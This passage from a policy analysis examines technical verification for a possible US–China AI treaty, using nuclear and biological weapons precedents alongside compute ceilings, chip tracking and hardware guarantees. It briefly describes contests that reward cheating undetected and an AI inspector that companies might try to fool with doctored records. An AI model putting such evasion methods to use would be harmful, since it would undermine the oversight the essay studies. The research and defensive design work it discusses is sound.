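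Shea and Mayhew disagree somewhat about how close the project was to completion. In 2008, Shea thought the governments could negotiate agreements within a few months, though significant practical issues remained. Mayhew stresses the unresolved problems, above all how each party could trust the equipment. If the IAEA supplied a machine, the Americans or Russians would examine it by secret methods, and might then reject it without explaining why or giving it back. If they approved it, the IAEA would have to make sure they had not tampered with it. The parties had agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they could finish.

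American and Russian laboratories kept developing the machine without the IAEA. They demonstrated a prototype in 2009 and satisfied Russian security officials, so in this case the engineering continued for at least seven years after it lost its customer. But the machine was not adopted, and Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament*, were still offering the framework to any nuclear-armed state willing to finish the details. The IAEA would also have to run its own checks on the prototype, and Mayhew points out that anyone reviving it would now have to defend it against computer attacks that few people worried about in 1996.

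The case supports the last step of the objection, but it also supports an early start. In the earlier model, a shortfall meant months of delay. Here the governments lost interest during the wait, and they lost the whole agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 15 per cent chance each year that a change of government or a quarrel ends the wish for an agreement. After a six-year wait, the chance that both sides still want it is 38 per cent (0.85^6). A two-year head start shortens the wait to four years and raises the chance to 52 per cent.

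Saving two years would also have moved the November 2001 date back to November 1999, when Clinton and Yeltsin were both still in office. But not all of the time went to technical work, and earlier research would not have prevented the distraction of the separate plutonium deal.

### Twenty-one measures and no protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no formal verification provisions. At a review conference in September 1991, some members proposed talks on adding them. According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), a critical history of those talks, the United States blocked the proposal because it thought no international body could verify the ban. It would agree only to a technical study by government experts, known as VEREX.

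The experts met in Geneva for four sessions of about two weeks each between March 1992 and September 1993. VEREX's *Report* (1993) covers 21 possible measures, from monitoring scientific publications to stationing inspectors permanently at a site. The experts considered what each measure could reveal, what it would require and whether it could distinguish permitted from prohibited work. They concluded that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but some would strengthen the convention. They tried out only five combinations, because 21 measures can be combined in about two million ways.

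The Netherlands and Canada also held a trial inspection at a large vaccine facility, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments said the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. This is useful evidence about whether an honest host can protect its secrets during an inspection, but not about whether inspectors would catch a host that was cheating.

Many of the measures needed an agreed list of dangerous organisms and quantities, which the experts struggled to draw up. Deciding how much of a dangerous bacterium a vaccine laboratory may keep is partly political, so the list is a fair example of the objection's first step.

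Ward calls the VEREX results "vague and inconclusive", but SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, saw the report at the time as a significant step. Governments went on to use it. A paper from the BWC Special Conference of September 1994 records the view that negotiators should not exclude any of the VEREX measures. Under the negotiating mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, negotiators were to consider those measures where appropriate. Talks on a binding protocol began in 1995, less than two years after VEREX finished.

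The talks collapsed in July 2001, when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that Washington could not support the draft protocol "even with changes". According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, he argued that inspections had almost no chance of finding anything useful at a site used for illicit work, but could expose the secrets of American companies and biological defence programmes. He added that a country could cheat in a facility it had no duty to declare, and that some countries were using the talks to attack export controls.

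An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country at that session not to support the protocol. Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway, because developing countries wanted binding promises of aid, and Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to dismantle export controls. The new administration claimed that Clinton would probably have rejected the text too, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, said his team would have "embraced" it.

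More field trials might have tested Mahley's claim that inspections would find nothing, but they could not have settled the dispute over exports. The talks also cast doubt on the objection's first step, because a negotiator's requirements can be worse than having none. VEREX had no agreed threshold quantities for dangerous organisms. Russia proposed thresholds during the protocol talks, and a facility that held less than the threshold would have counted as compliant. Ward suspects that Russia wanted them to protect an illegal programme of its own.

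The best evidence for this objection is that nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of verification since 1993, according to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings. But that gap began two years before the protocol talks, and the six years of talks produced no new study either, even though negotiators then wanted the research.

The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) acknowledges VEREX and proposes a new system that includes satellite images analysed by AI. The convention's members are also slowly discussing verification again. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that their working group ended its December 2025 session without a final report. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists compliance and verification among the subjects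 for the 2027 review conference. If the members then decide they want a protocol, the last thorough technical study will be 34 years old.

### The chain applied to AI

IFP wrote in 2026 that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world were working on technical AI verification. The larger workshop in May 2026 suggests wider interest, though much of that interest was commercial.

Baker and colleagues list two philanthropic funders as partial exceptions to a general lack of work on the problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million for research on FlexHEGs in 2024. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy announced an expected $2 million to $10 million for mechanisms built into hardware, only some of them for verification. These grants cannot be all the money in the field, because if a specialist costs $300,000 a year, 50 of them cost $15 million, more than both grants together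 even at the top of the range. Project Vela's $66 million a year was more than four times that $15 million, even before adjusting for inflation.

Hardware is expensive for a field of this size. IFP says that one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack-scale system more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The 2024 grant would have covered one rack and left about $1 million for everything else. Participants in the Berkeley workshop thought that cheaper, small demonstrations with ordinary components could be fairly close to what a treaty needs. But a team needs access to one of the latest racks to test whether a tap or an enclosure works on it, and may have to break the rack.

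IFP found in 2026 that no organisation had a mandate to ensure that verification tools would be ready if governments needed them soon. It recommended new research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, a scheme for technical problems that universities and companies cannot easily solve. IFP suggests using X-Labs for verification. Even one per cent of its budget, $15 million, would be more than either of the grants that Baker and colleagues list.

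The objection's first step applies less well to AI, because the Berkeley participants mostly agreed on a first design without any government telling them what to verify. The plutonium experts similarly worked from a 1 per cent figure that nobody had adopted. Money and access to hardware are weak points, and testing by skilled attackers looks weaker still. Mainland China, which would be one side of any agreement, is hardly involved. People at the workshop thought it had essentially no research community working on verification for an AI treaty.

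### Other people who would pay

One reply is that people other than negotiators may want the research. Export control has already advanced chip tracking. Companies pay for confidential computing to protect data on rented chips, and AI developers want to stop spies from stealing their models. Baker and colleagues add that chipmakers might sell more abroad if they could show how foreign buyers used the chips, because the US government could then replace some of its blanket bans. IFP suggests agreements between companies, who could check, for example, that none of them trains models on data from research into making viruses more dangerous.

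How far these customers can replace a negotiator depends on whom they distrust.

| Customer | Whom it has to guard against | Whom it can usually still trust |
|---|---|---|
| A bank renting AI chips | Hackers, other customers, the cloud company | The chipmaker |
| An AI company protecting its models | Foreign intelligence agencies, disloyal staff | Its own management |
| Two AI companies with an agreement | Each other | Shared suppliers, the courts |
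| A domestic regulator | The company it regulates | The chipmaker, the courts |
| Washington checking exported American chips | The foreign owner and its government | The chipmaker |
| A verifier under a treaty between rivals | The owner, the chipmaker and their government | Only its own people and equipment |

Baker and colleagues explain why the last row is so different. Someone who trusts a chip's designer doesn't need to compare the finished chip with its published design. Someone who trusts the counters inside the chip doesn't need separate power sensors to estimate how much computation it did. Someone who wrote the program running on the chips worries less that it contains something malicious. Commercial customers can usually rely on at least one of these, so they have little reason to pay for the checks that a treaty would require.

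The regulator may need the least new technology. IFP thinks a government might already be able to enforce rules on its own companies by threatening legal action.

AI companies do have to protect their models from hostile states, and their spending on this could fund some important parts of a verification system. One is a secure hypervisor, the software that keeps programs on the same machine apart. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found over 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. A security expert told Baker and colleagues that one of these hypervisors would be suitable even for high-stakes uses, at least after extensive auditing. Baker and colleagues expect that the wish to protect AI models would make such software easier to fund.

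But this kind of security can make verification harder. IFP warns that verification equipment can give attackers new ways into a data centre, and recommends building one site for maximum security and another for verification. Better security would also make it harder for intelligence agencies to break into the networks of the other side's data centres, which is one of the few ways to monitor them without consent.

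These customers will therefore pay for many of the components, but not all. Few of them need power sensors that work when nobody trusts the chip, or a cluster that two enemies can both inspect. A funder interested in a treaty should probably fund those and leave confidential computing to the market.

### A consortium as a substitute negotiator

IFP proposes to address the lack of a customer for this research with an AI Verification Consortium of government, industry and philanthropy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would lead it together with companies. The consortium would decide what the tools should be able to verify and by when. It would also give grants, share test hardware, plan a fully verifiable data centre and tell diplomats what is feasible.

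IFP proposes a competition to address the lack of skilled attackers. Each team would receive a small cluster, run real AI work on it and sign mock agreements with the other teams, such as a rule that allows running models but not training them. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. This would give engineers the requirements and opponents that a negotiation normally supplies. IFP acknowledges that no such contest could match what the best government hackers would do against a real treaty, but argues that it would be better than having no opponents.

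Smaller prizes could work for narrower problems. IFP cites an industry-funded contest that distributed over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. It produced average speed-ups of between 2.3 and 11.3 times, and up to 150 times in one category. A speed-up of 150 times is just over seven doublings, and a proof of frontier training may need twenty or more. Still, the progress was cheap, and the entrants knew what counted as success without a treaty.

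Foreign governments would be harder to convince. IFP wants the US government involved partly because leading AI companies may not cooperate closely without it. It admits that this could make other governments trust the tools less, but judges that a quick start probably matters more than international support. In the plutonium project, by contrast, Russians and Americans developed the machine together. Russian security officials were satisfied with it, but 13 years passed between the launch of the initiative and the demonstration. An American consortium could probably produce prototypes much sooner, but the Chinese government might then want to start over with its own.

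The risk seems acceptable for sensors, software and test methods, which Chinese experts could later examine or copy. It is greater for a trusted cluster, which both sides have to accept. IFP recommends talks with Beijing on which technologies each side would use and in what setting. Even a short, non-binding exchange would give engineers on both sides better requirements than a consortium could invent.

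### Whether better tools change what governments want

A consortium could repair every step of the chain and still produce tools that nobody uses, because tools may not create political will. Participants at the Berkeley workshop reached no clear consensus on this. Some argued that verification would directly answer the most common argument for racing ahead, which is that a rival would not stop. JD Vance, the US vice-president, has raised this worry about a pause. Other participants thought that governments currently expect to gain more from faster AI than they would lose, and that being able to check a rival would not change this by itself.

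A theory of why arms control is rare, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, helps to distinguish these positions. As War on the Rocks summarises it, a state needs to see enough of its rival to know whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when satellites and spies cannot verify compliance on their own, and when permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building.

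In simplified form, let a be the least access that would reliably expose cheating, and s the most access that a state can give without endangering itself. An agreement then needs two things:

- Both sides prefer mutual restraint to an unrestricted race.
- a is no greater than s.

Research can lower a, as the information barrier did for plutonium by letting inspectors rely on three coloured lights instead of the full measurements. But research can't guarantee the first condition. War on the Rocks makes the same point, and warns that AI may be an especially bad case. If a large lead in AI gives a lasting and decisive advantage, the country that expects to lead has little reason to accept even a duty to warn its rival about large training runs.

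The article also describes work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why some weapons are easier to monitor. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall in between because they are easy to spot, but the same chips can do permitted, forbidden and secret government work. In the terms used here, a is high and s is low, so research on monitoring them without exposing secrets could help more than it would for missiles.

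Doubt about political will weakens the catalyst version of the argument much more than the readiness version. The disagreement at Berkeley suggests that even people who build the tools are unsure of the catalyst version. The readiness version is less affected because, if an accident or attack one day makes both governments prefer restraint, they will need an a no greater than s and will have little time to find one.

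### Studying as a way to put off talks

Research can also give governments a reason to do nothing. In 1991 the United States accepted VEREX as a compromise that kept formal negotiations from starting. Ward says supporters of a protocol found the study useful too, as a "convenient placeholder" while they waited for American policy to change.

VEREX seems to have caused little delay. The United States would have blocked the talks even without it, and changed its position only under Clinton, who took office in January 1993. The experts finished that September, so governments that were now willing to negotiate waited about eight months for them. The governments then took another year to hold the conference that set the mandate.

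A longer study could do more harm. When Shea considered reviving the Trilateral Initiative as a joint research effort, he called it the low-risk option because nobody would have to commit to anything, but he warned that it might become a "perpetual experiment". An AI consortium would also be tempted to keep experimenting, because there will always be another attack to test against or a new generation of chips to support. An official who dislikes limits on AI could then truthfully say that the tools are not ready.

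Scientists alone cannot prevent this, but the terms of a study can make it harder. The VEREX mandate called for a report, preferably before the end of 1993, and the group met that date. The mandate also let a majority of the convention's members call a conference to consider the results, so the United States could not have blocked discussion of the report by itself. An AI research programme could publish a yearly list of the rules that inspectors could check with existing methods and those that need more work. A majority rule would not work between only two governments, since either could refuse, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree in advance on a date to discuss whatever tools existed by then.

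## The objection that research prepares for the wrong treaty terms

Research can succeed technically and still produce the wrong tool. Suppose that engineers spend 2027 and 2028 building a device that counts the operations in a training run and raises an alarm at 10^26. Skilled attackers fail to break it, and factories can make it. In January 2029, the United States and China decide that they want an agreement, but one that limits how much AI research AI systems do on their own. Most of that research involves no training run anywhere near 10^26 operations, so they have no use for the device.

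The earlier test for whether early work is worth its cost (p × m × v > c) ignored this possibility. Let q be the chance that the tool suits the agreement governments eventually want, supposing they want one. The work is then worth doing if

p × q × m × v > c

In the earlier example, a first year of research paid for itself if a month of a working agreement was worth more than $125 million. That threshold rises to $500 million if the tool suits only one of four equally likely agreements, but stays the same if the tool suits all four.

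### How fast a compute ceiling goes out of date

Scher and Thiergart chose a ceiling on training compute as a test case in 2024, partly because it was a major focus of research and policy, but they called the size of a run a highly imperfect proxy for danger. The proxy gets worse each year as training methods improve. Negotiators might set the ceiling at 10^26 operations because they fear what larger models could do. If algorithms then become 3 times as efficient each year, after two years a developer needs one ninth of the compute to train an equally capable model, or one thirty-sixth if the yearly gain is 6 times. The table shows how many chips could then match the 96-day run from the first section, which used 30,000 chips.

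| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed for a 96-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 30,000 |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8,300 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 830 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 300 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |

In the last row, the run fits into a single server. Published estimates cover this whole range.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. But the study's data stop in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

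*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated a rate of about 3.5 times a year by a different method. It measured the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, calculated how much extra compute would have produced that growth, and subtracted the compute that developers had actually added. The paper advises caution because it estimated the effect of compute from only two families of models.

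Higher estimates usually count more kinds of improvement. IFP estimates an improvement of at least 10 times a year, counting better data, training after the main run and extra computation when a model answers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compared the smallest training runs that reached each level on an index of ability. A reader of the LessWrong version replied that 60 was too high but 3 was too low.

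The data can't settle this yet. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that, across individual models, ability at a fixed training budget had risen by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's own scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. A ceiling set in 2027 would probably be badly out of date by 2029, but nobody can say whether verifiers should then look for 300 chips or 3,000 chips.

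The past rate of algorithmic progress may also not continue under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain came from growing compute budgets, which rose about 4.1 times a year for notable models, because some improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. For runs fixed at 10^18 operations, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months, or grew 1.9 times a year. Nearly all of that gain came from one change, the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use. These runs are a hundred million times smaller than the ceiling of 10^26 operations, so they are a poor guide to the rate near it.

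Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. A compute ceiling that everybody obeyed might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that would make it less effective. But developers could still apply methods they had already discovered, and countries outside the agreement could continue large experiments.

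Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold AI below a fixed level indefinitely. They propose using verification to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If governments needed longer, they could restrict chip production and perhaps the most expensive experiments on algorithms, though these restrictions would be costly.

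War on the Rocks distinguishes hidden clusters, which are a problem of detection, from runs divided among several companies or countries, which are a problem of accounting and attribution. Better tools can help with both. But better algorithms change how much a permitted run can achieve, so negotiators would have to change the rule itself. Engineers should therefore make any threshold a setting that the parties can jointly revise, and they should expect it to fall. By Shavit's formula, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 would require inspectors to check about a hundred times as many chips.

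### Computation that a narrow rule misses

How much a ceiling covers depends on what the treaty counts as training. IFP calls reinforcement learning a key driver of recent progress, and says outsiders still don't understand well how its scale affects a model's abilities. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 8 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Of the reinforcement learning operations, 7 × 10^25 are used for the model's own attempts at problems and 1 × 10^25 for adjusting the weights.

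The developer's total is 1.4 × 10^26 operations, 40 per cent over the limit. If the treaty counts only the operations that adjust the weights, the total is 7 × 10^25, which is 30 per cent under the limit. A device that counts every operation can help verify a limit on all operations, and can also help verify a limit on weight adjustment if it records what the operations were for. A device that can only recognise weight adjustment is useless for verifying a limit on all operations.

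Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, using little compute of their own. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from doing this with American models could add about seven months to the US lead. A verifier who counted every operation would still have to examine the training data to find out where the answers came from.

Training over many sites also undermines the assumption that a large run needs a large building. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had capacity for more than 10 megawatts. Under the assumptions in the section on chip tracking, 100,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, or about 15 if dividing the run made it 30 per cent slower. A search for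 giant buildings would miss these sites, but a chip register would still be useful because it covers chips wherever they are.

Bandwidth limits are more exposed to this change. In Scher and Thiergart's example, based on Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, a group of chips needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth for training with ordinary methods as for answering text questions. But researchers have trained small models with chips exchanging data a hundred or more times less often, and others have compressed each exchange about a hundredfold while adjusting existing models. If both methods work together on a frontier model, the ratio drops to about 150.

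Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of one megabit a second, which would still slow such a run about a hundredfold. (This is much tighter than the one-gigabit limit in the earlier example, mainly because they assume about two bytes per token instead of 200.) Another hundredfold improvement in distributed training would make the limit almost useless. They think the gap is unlikely to close completely but expect that the limits will need revising. Operators would also need occasional fast transfers, since loading the Llama model through a one-megabit link would take 75 days.

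### From the size of models to the pace of research

The provision people ask for has already changed once. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart studied a cap on the size of a training run, and by July 2026 employees were asking in their letter for ways to pace automated AI research. As illustrations only, IFP lists possible thresholds for such a rule, including how much models improve over a given period and an AI system's discovery of an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method.

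A research limit would cover work that a ceiling on single runs does not. An experiment of 10^22 operations would take 256 of the chips in the first section's example a little over a day. A company could do 5,000 of these experiments in a year and use 5 × 10^25 operations in total, half of what the ceiling allows for one run. The AI systems that propose the experiments and write the code mostly produce text, so their traffic can look much like that of a chatbot serving customers. A bandwidth limit would hardly interfere with the experiments or with these AI systems.

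The verifier would have to learn why the experiments took place and how much of the work people supervised. IFP suggests having a trusted AI inspector read the sensitive records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then lose its memory of the records. The company could prepare records designed to fool the inspector, and IFP expects a constant contest between the two. IFP also says some rules may never be verifiable, such as one that permits reinforcement learning only when its purpose is to make models safer.

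### How much different rules have in common

A possible reply to this objection is Baker and colleagues' view that verifying most rules requires the same information about models, data and code. They test this by translating nine hypothetical rules, from regular safety tests to limits on military AI, into rules about those three things. To verify a halt, for example, the verifier checks that no stronger model with a suspicious training history has appeared and that the halted model is not producing new answers at scale. To verify a limit on military AI, the verifier could look for weapons data in the training material.

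The reply is persuasive for large projects, but Baker and colleagues deliberately leave out small ones. Their scope includes a rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data but may not include a rule about all of it, because a developer could break that rule with very little compute. They also define a large project by its number of chips, so as chips improve, a project must perform more operations to count as large. An ability that requires a large project in 2027 may therefore require only a small one, outside their system, a few years later.

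The table below rates how well each tool would help verify four possible provisions, assuming the tool works as designed. "Helps" means the tool checks the central fact in the rule, "partly" means it provides some of the evidence, and "fails" means it adds little. These ratings are rough judgements that no trial has tested.

| Tool | Training ceiling | Mandatory evaluation | Limits on automated research | Inventory of chips |
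|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | Partly | Partly | Partly | Helps |
| Attestation secure against governments | Helps | Helps | Partly | Partly |
| Network taps with a trusted cluster | Partly | Helps | Partly | Fails |
| Bandwidth limits | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power sensors | Partly | Fails | Fails | Partly |
| Proofs of training | Helps | Partly | Partly | Fails |
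| Inference-only chips | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Inspectors and interviews | Partly | Partly | Helps | Helps |

A chip register is partly useful for the first three provisions because it makes activity harder to hide. Judging by the table, Baker and colleagues' reply holds fairly well for the register, attestation and the trusted cluster, but not for bandwidth limits or inference-only chips, which depend on one particular way of building AI.

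No technical tool in the table is rated above "partly" for automated research. Records of models, data and code can show what the chips did, but they may not show how far people directed the work. Inspectors can ask the staff, but a loyal team could lie. So if governments adopt the kind of rule suggested in the employees' letter, verifying it may depend more on people than most current researchers assume.

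Even an inventory of chips can go out of date. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US government had to revise its definition of advanced chips for export control, and that gaming chips might one day be useful in large training runs. The inventory should therefore include more kinds of chip than today's rules require, at least at the factory, where recording them adds little work.

### Tools that the other side refuses

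A verification tool can suit the treaty's terms and still fail because of who made it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

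Whether the regulator was sincerely worried or wanted something to bargain with, Beijing could raise the same objection if Washington later offered this kind of hardware as treaty equipment. The Chip Security Act would strengthen that objection, because American law would then require exporters to ensure that someone could check where the chips were.

Governments have some reason to be suspicious of foreign security designs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. They consider several ways to get rivals to trust the same equipment:

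- **Open designs.** Outsiders can examine components such as OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, before anyone adopts them. These projects usually have little money, and a careful examination could still miss a subtle weakness.
- **Joint designs.** Engineers from both sides develop the equipment together and justify every choice, which makes it harder for one side to slip in a flaw.
- **Duplicate parts.** Each side supplies a security processor built to the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Each side could also supply an enclosure, with one inside the other.
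- **Opposed designs.** Each side builds the enclosures that guard the other's chips, so both want an enclosure that their rival can't open.

Duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, which Aarne and Petrie consider tolerable. They would not use opposed designs for the security processor, because a deliberate flaw could let one side restrict the other's chips.

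An American team working alone in 2027 can publish its designs, record the reason for each choice, and specify how the parts connect so that a Chinese team could build a replacement for any of them. Aarne and Petrie expect software and chip logic to be easier for outsiders to check than enclosures, because people can prove more about software and logic mathematically. Beijing is therefore most likely to require a redesign of the enclosure. The team could sensibly build a few enclosures to learn how people break them, but it should wait for a Chinese partner before ordering them from a factory.

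### Monitoring equipment in the wrong hands

A government that never signs a treaty could still use the verification tools. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate information and power. They would limit monitoring to large-scale computing, vet sensors thoroughly and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. They note that better lie detection would make interviews more useful to a verifier but could be abused.

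Some tools could do much more harm than others. A power meter can reveal how busy a data centre is, while a device that can switch off chips gives whoever controls it power over every company that depends on them. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues observe that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

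A harmless record can become more dangerous over time because, as War on the Rocks points out, a rival can keep compliance data and analyse them years later with better AI. Designers can reduce this risk by recording less and deleting what the verifier no longer needs. If the threshold for dangerous work one day falls to a few ordinary computers, monitoring that once covered large data centres would also have to reach into small businesses or homes.

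### A rule for choosing early work

These considerations suggest that a funder should start work now if it meets three conditions:

- Waiting would delay an agreement, or lose something that later spending could not restore.
- The result would help, at least partly, with three or more of the four provisions.
- Misuse would do limited harm, or the design itself can limit the harm.

Work that fails either of the first two conditions can wait, while work that fails only the third needs a safer version before anyone builds it at scale. The next table applies these conditions to the six items that Scher and Thiergart said needed early development. One item combined chip tracking with concentrating chips in fewer places, and the table covers only the tracking.

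| Item | Cost of waiting | Provisions it would help with | Harm if misused | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track existing chips | Unrecorded stock grows | Four | Moderate | Start |
| Track the chip supply chain | Unrecorded stock grows | Four | Moderate | Start |
| Mutually trusted data centre | Building trust may take years | Three | High, but easier to contain at a small site | Start, with open or joint designs |
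| FlexHEGs | One to five years | Four | High if they can disable chips | Start with versions that only verify |
| Security for model weights | Theft is irreversible | Three | Low | Start, mostly at companies' expense |
| Inference-only chips | At least two years | One | Low | Wait |

Tracking passes most easily because keeping records commits a government to very little, though it would have to decide who can see them. To concentrate chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest tighter export controls and incentives for small owners to move their chips into large data centres, so that a verifier has fewer governments and operators to deal with. They concede that the controls could speed up China's own chip production. The controls could also annoy the partner whose consent the agreement needs, so they should wait. Their advice not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where inspectors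 would struggle to get permission to enter, has fewer drawbacks.

The trusted data centre has to hold both sides' secrets, so its designers should settle early what information can leave the building. A FlexHEG that only reports violations could not enforce the terms automatically, but it would be much less dangerous if one government took control of it. Building prototypes and testing attacks on them satisfy the rule, but mass production does not until the parties know what they want the device to check and who will be allowed to change its settings.

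Security for model weights was not in the earlier table because it does not verify anything by itself. It would still be useful under several possible treaty terms, because a stolen model could escape a required evaluation, do unmonitored research, or give a thief abilities that a training ceiling was meant to deny.

Inference-only chips would help with one provision, a training ceiling that leaves companies free to serve customers, and changes in training methods may make them useless even for that. A few paper studies of whether such a chip is possible would cost little. Anything more can wait until the United States and China begin discussing such a ceiling.
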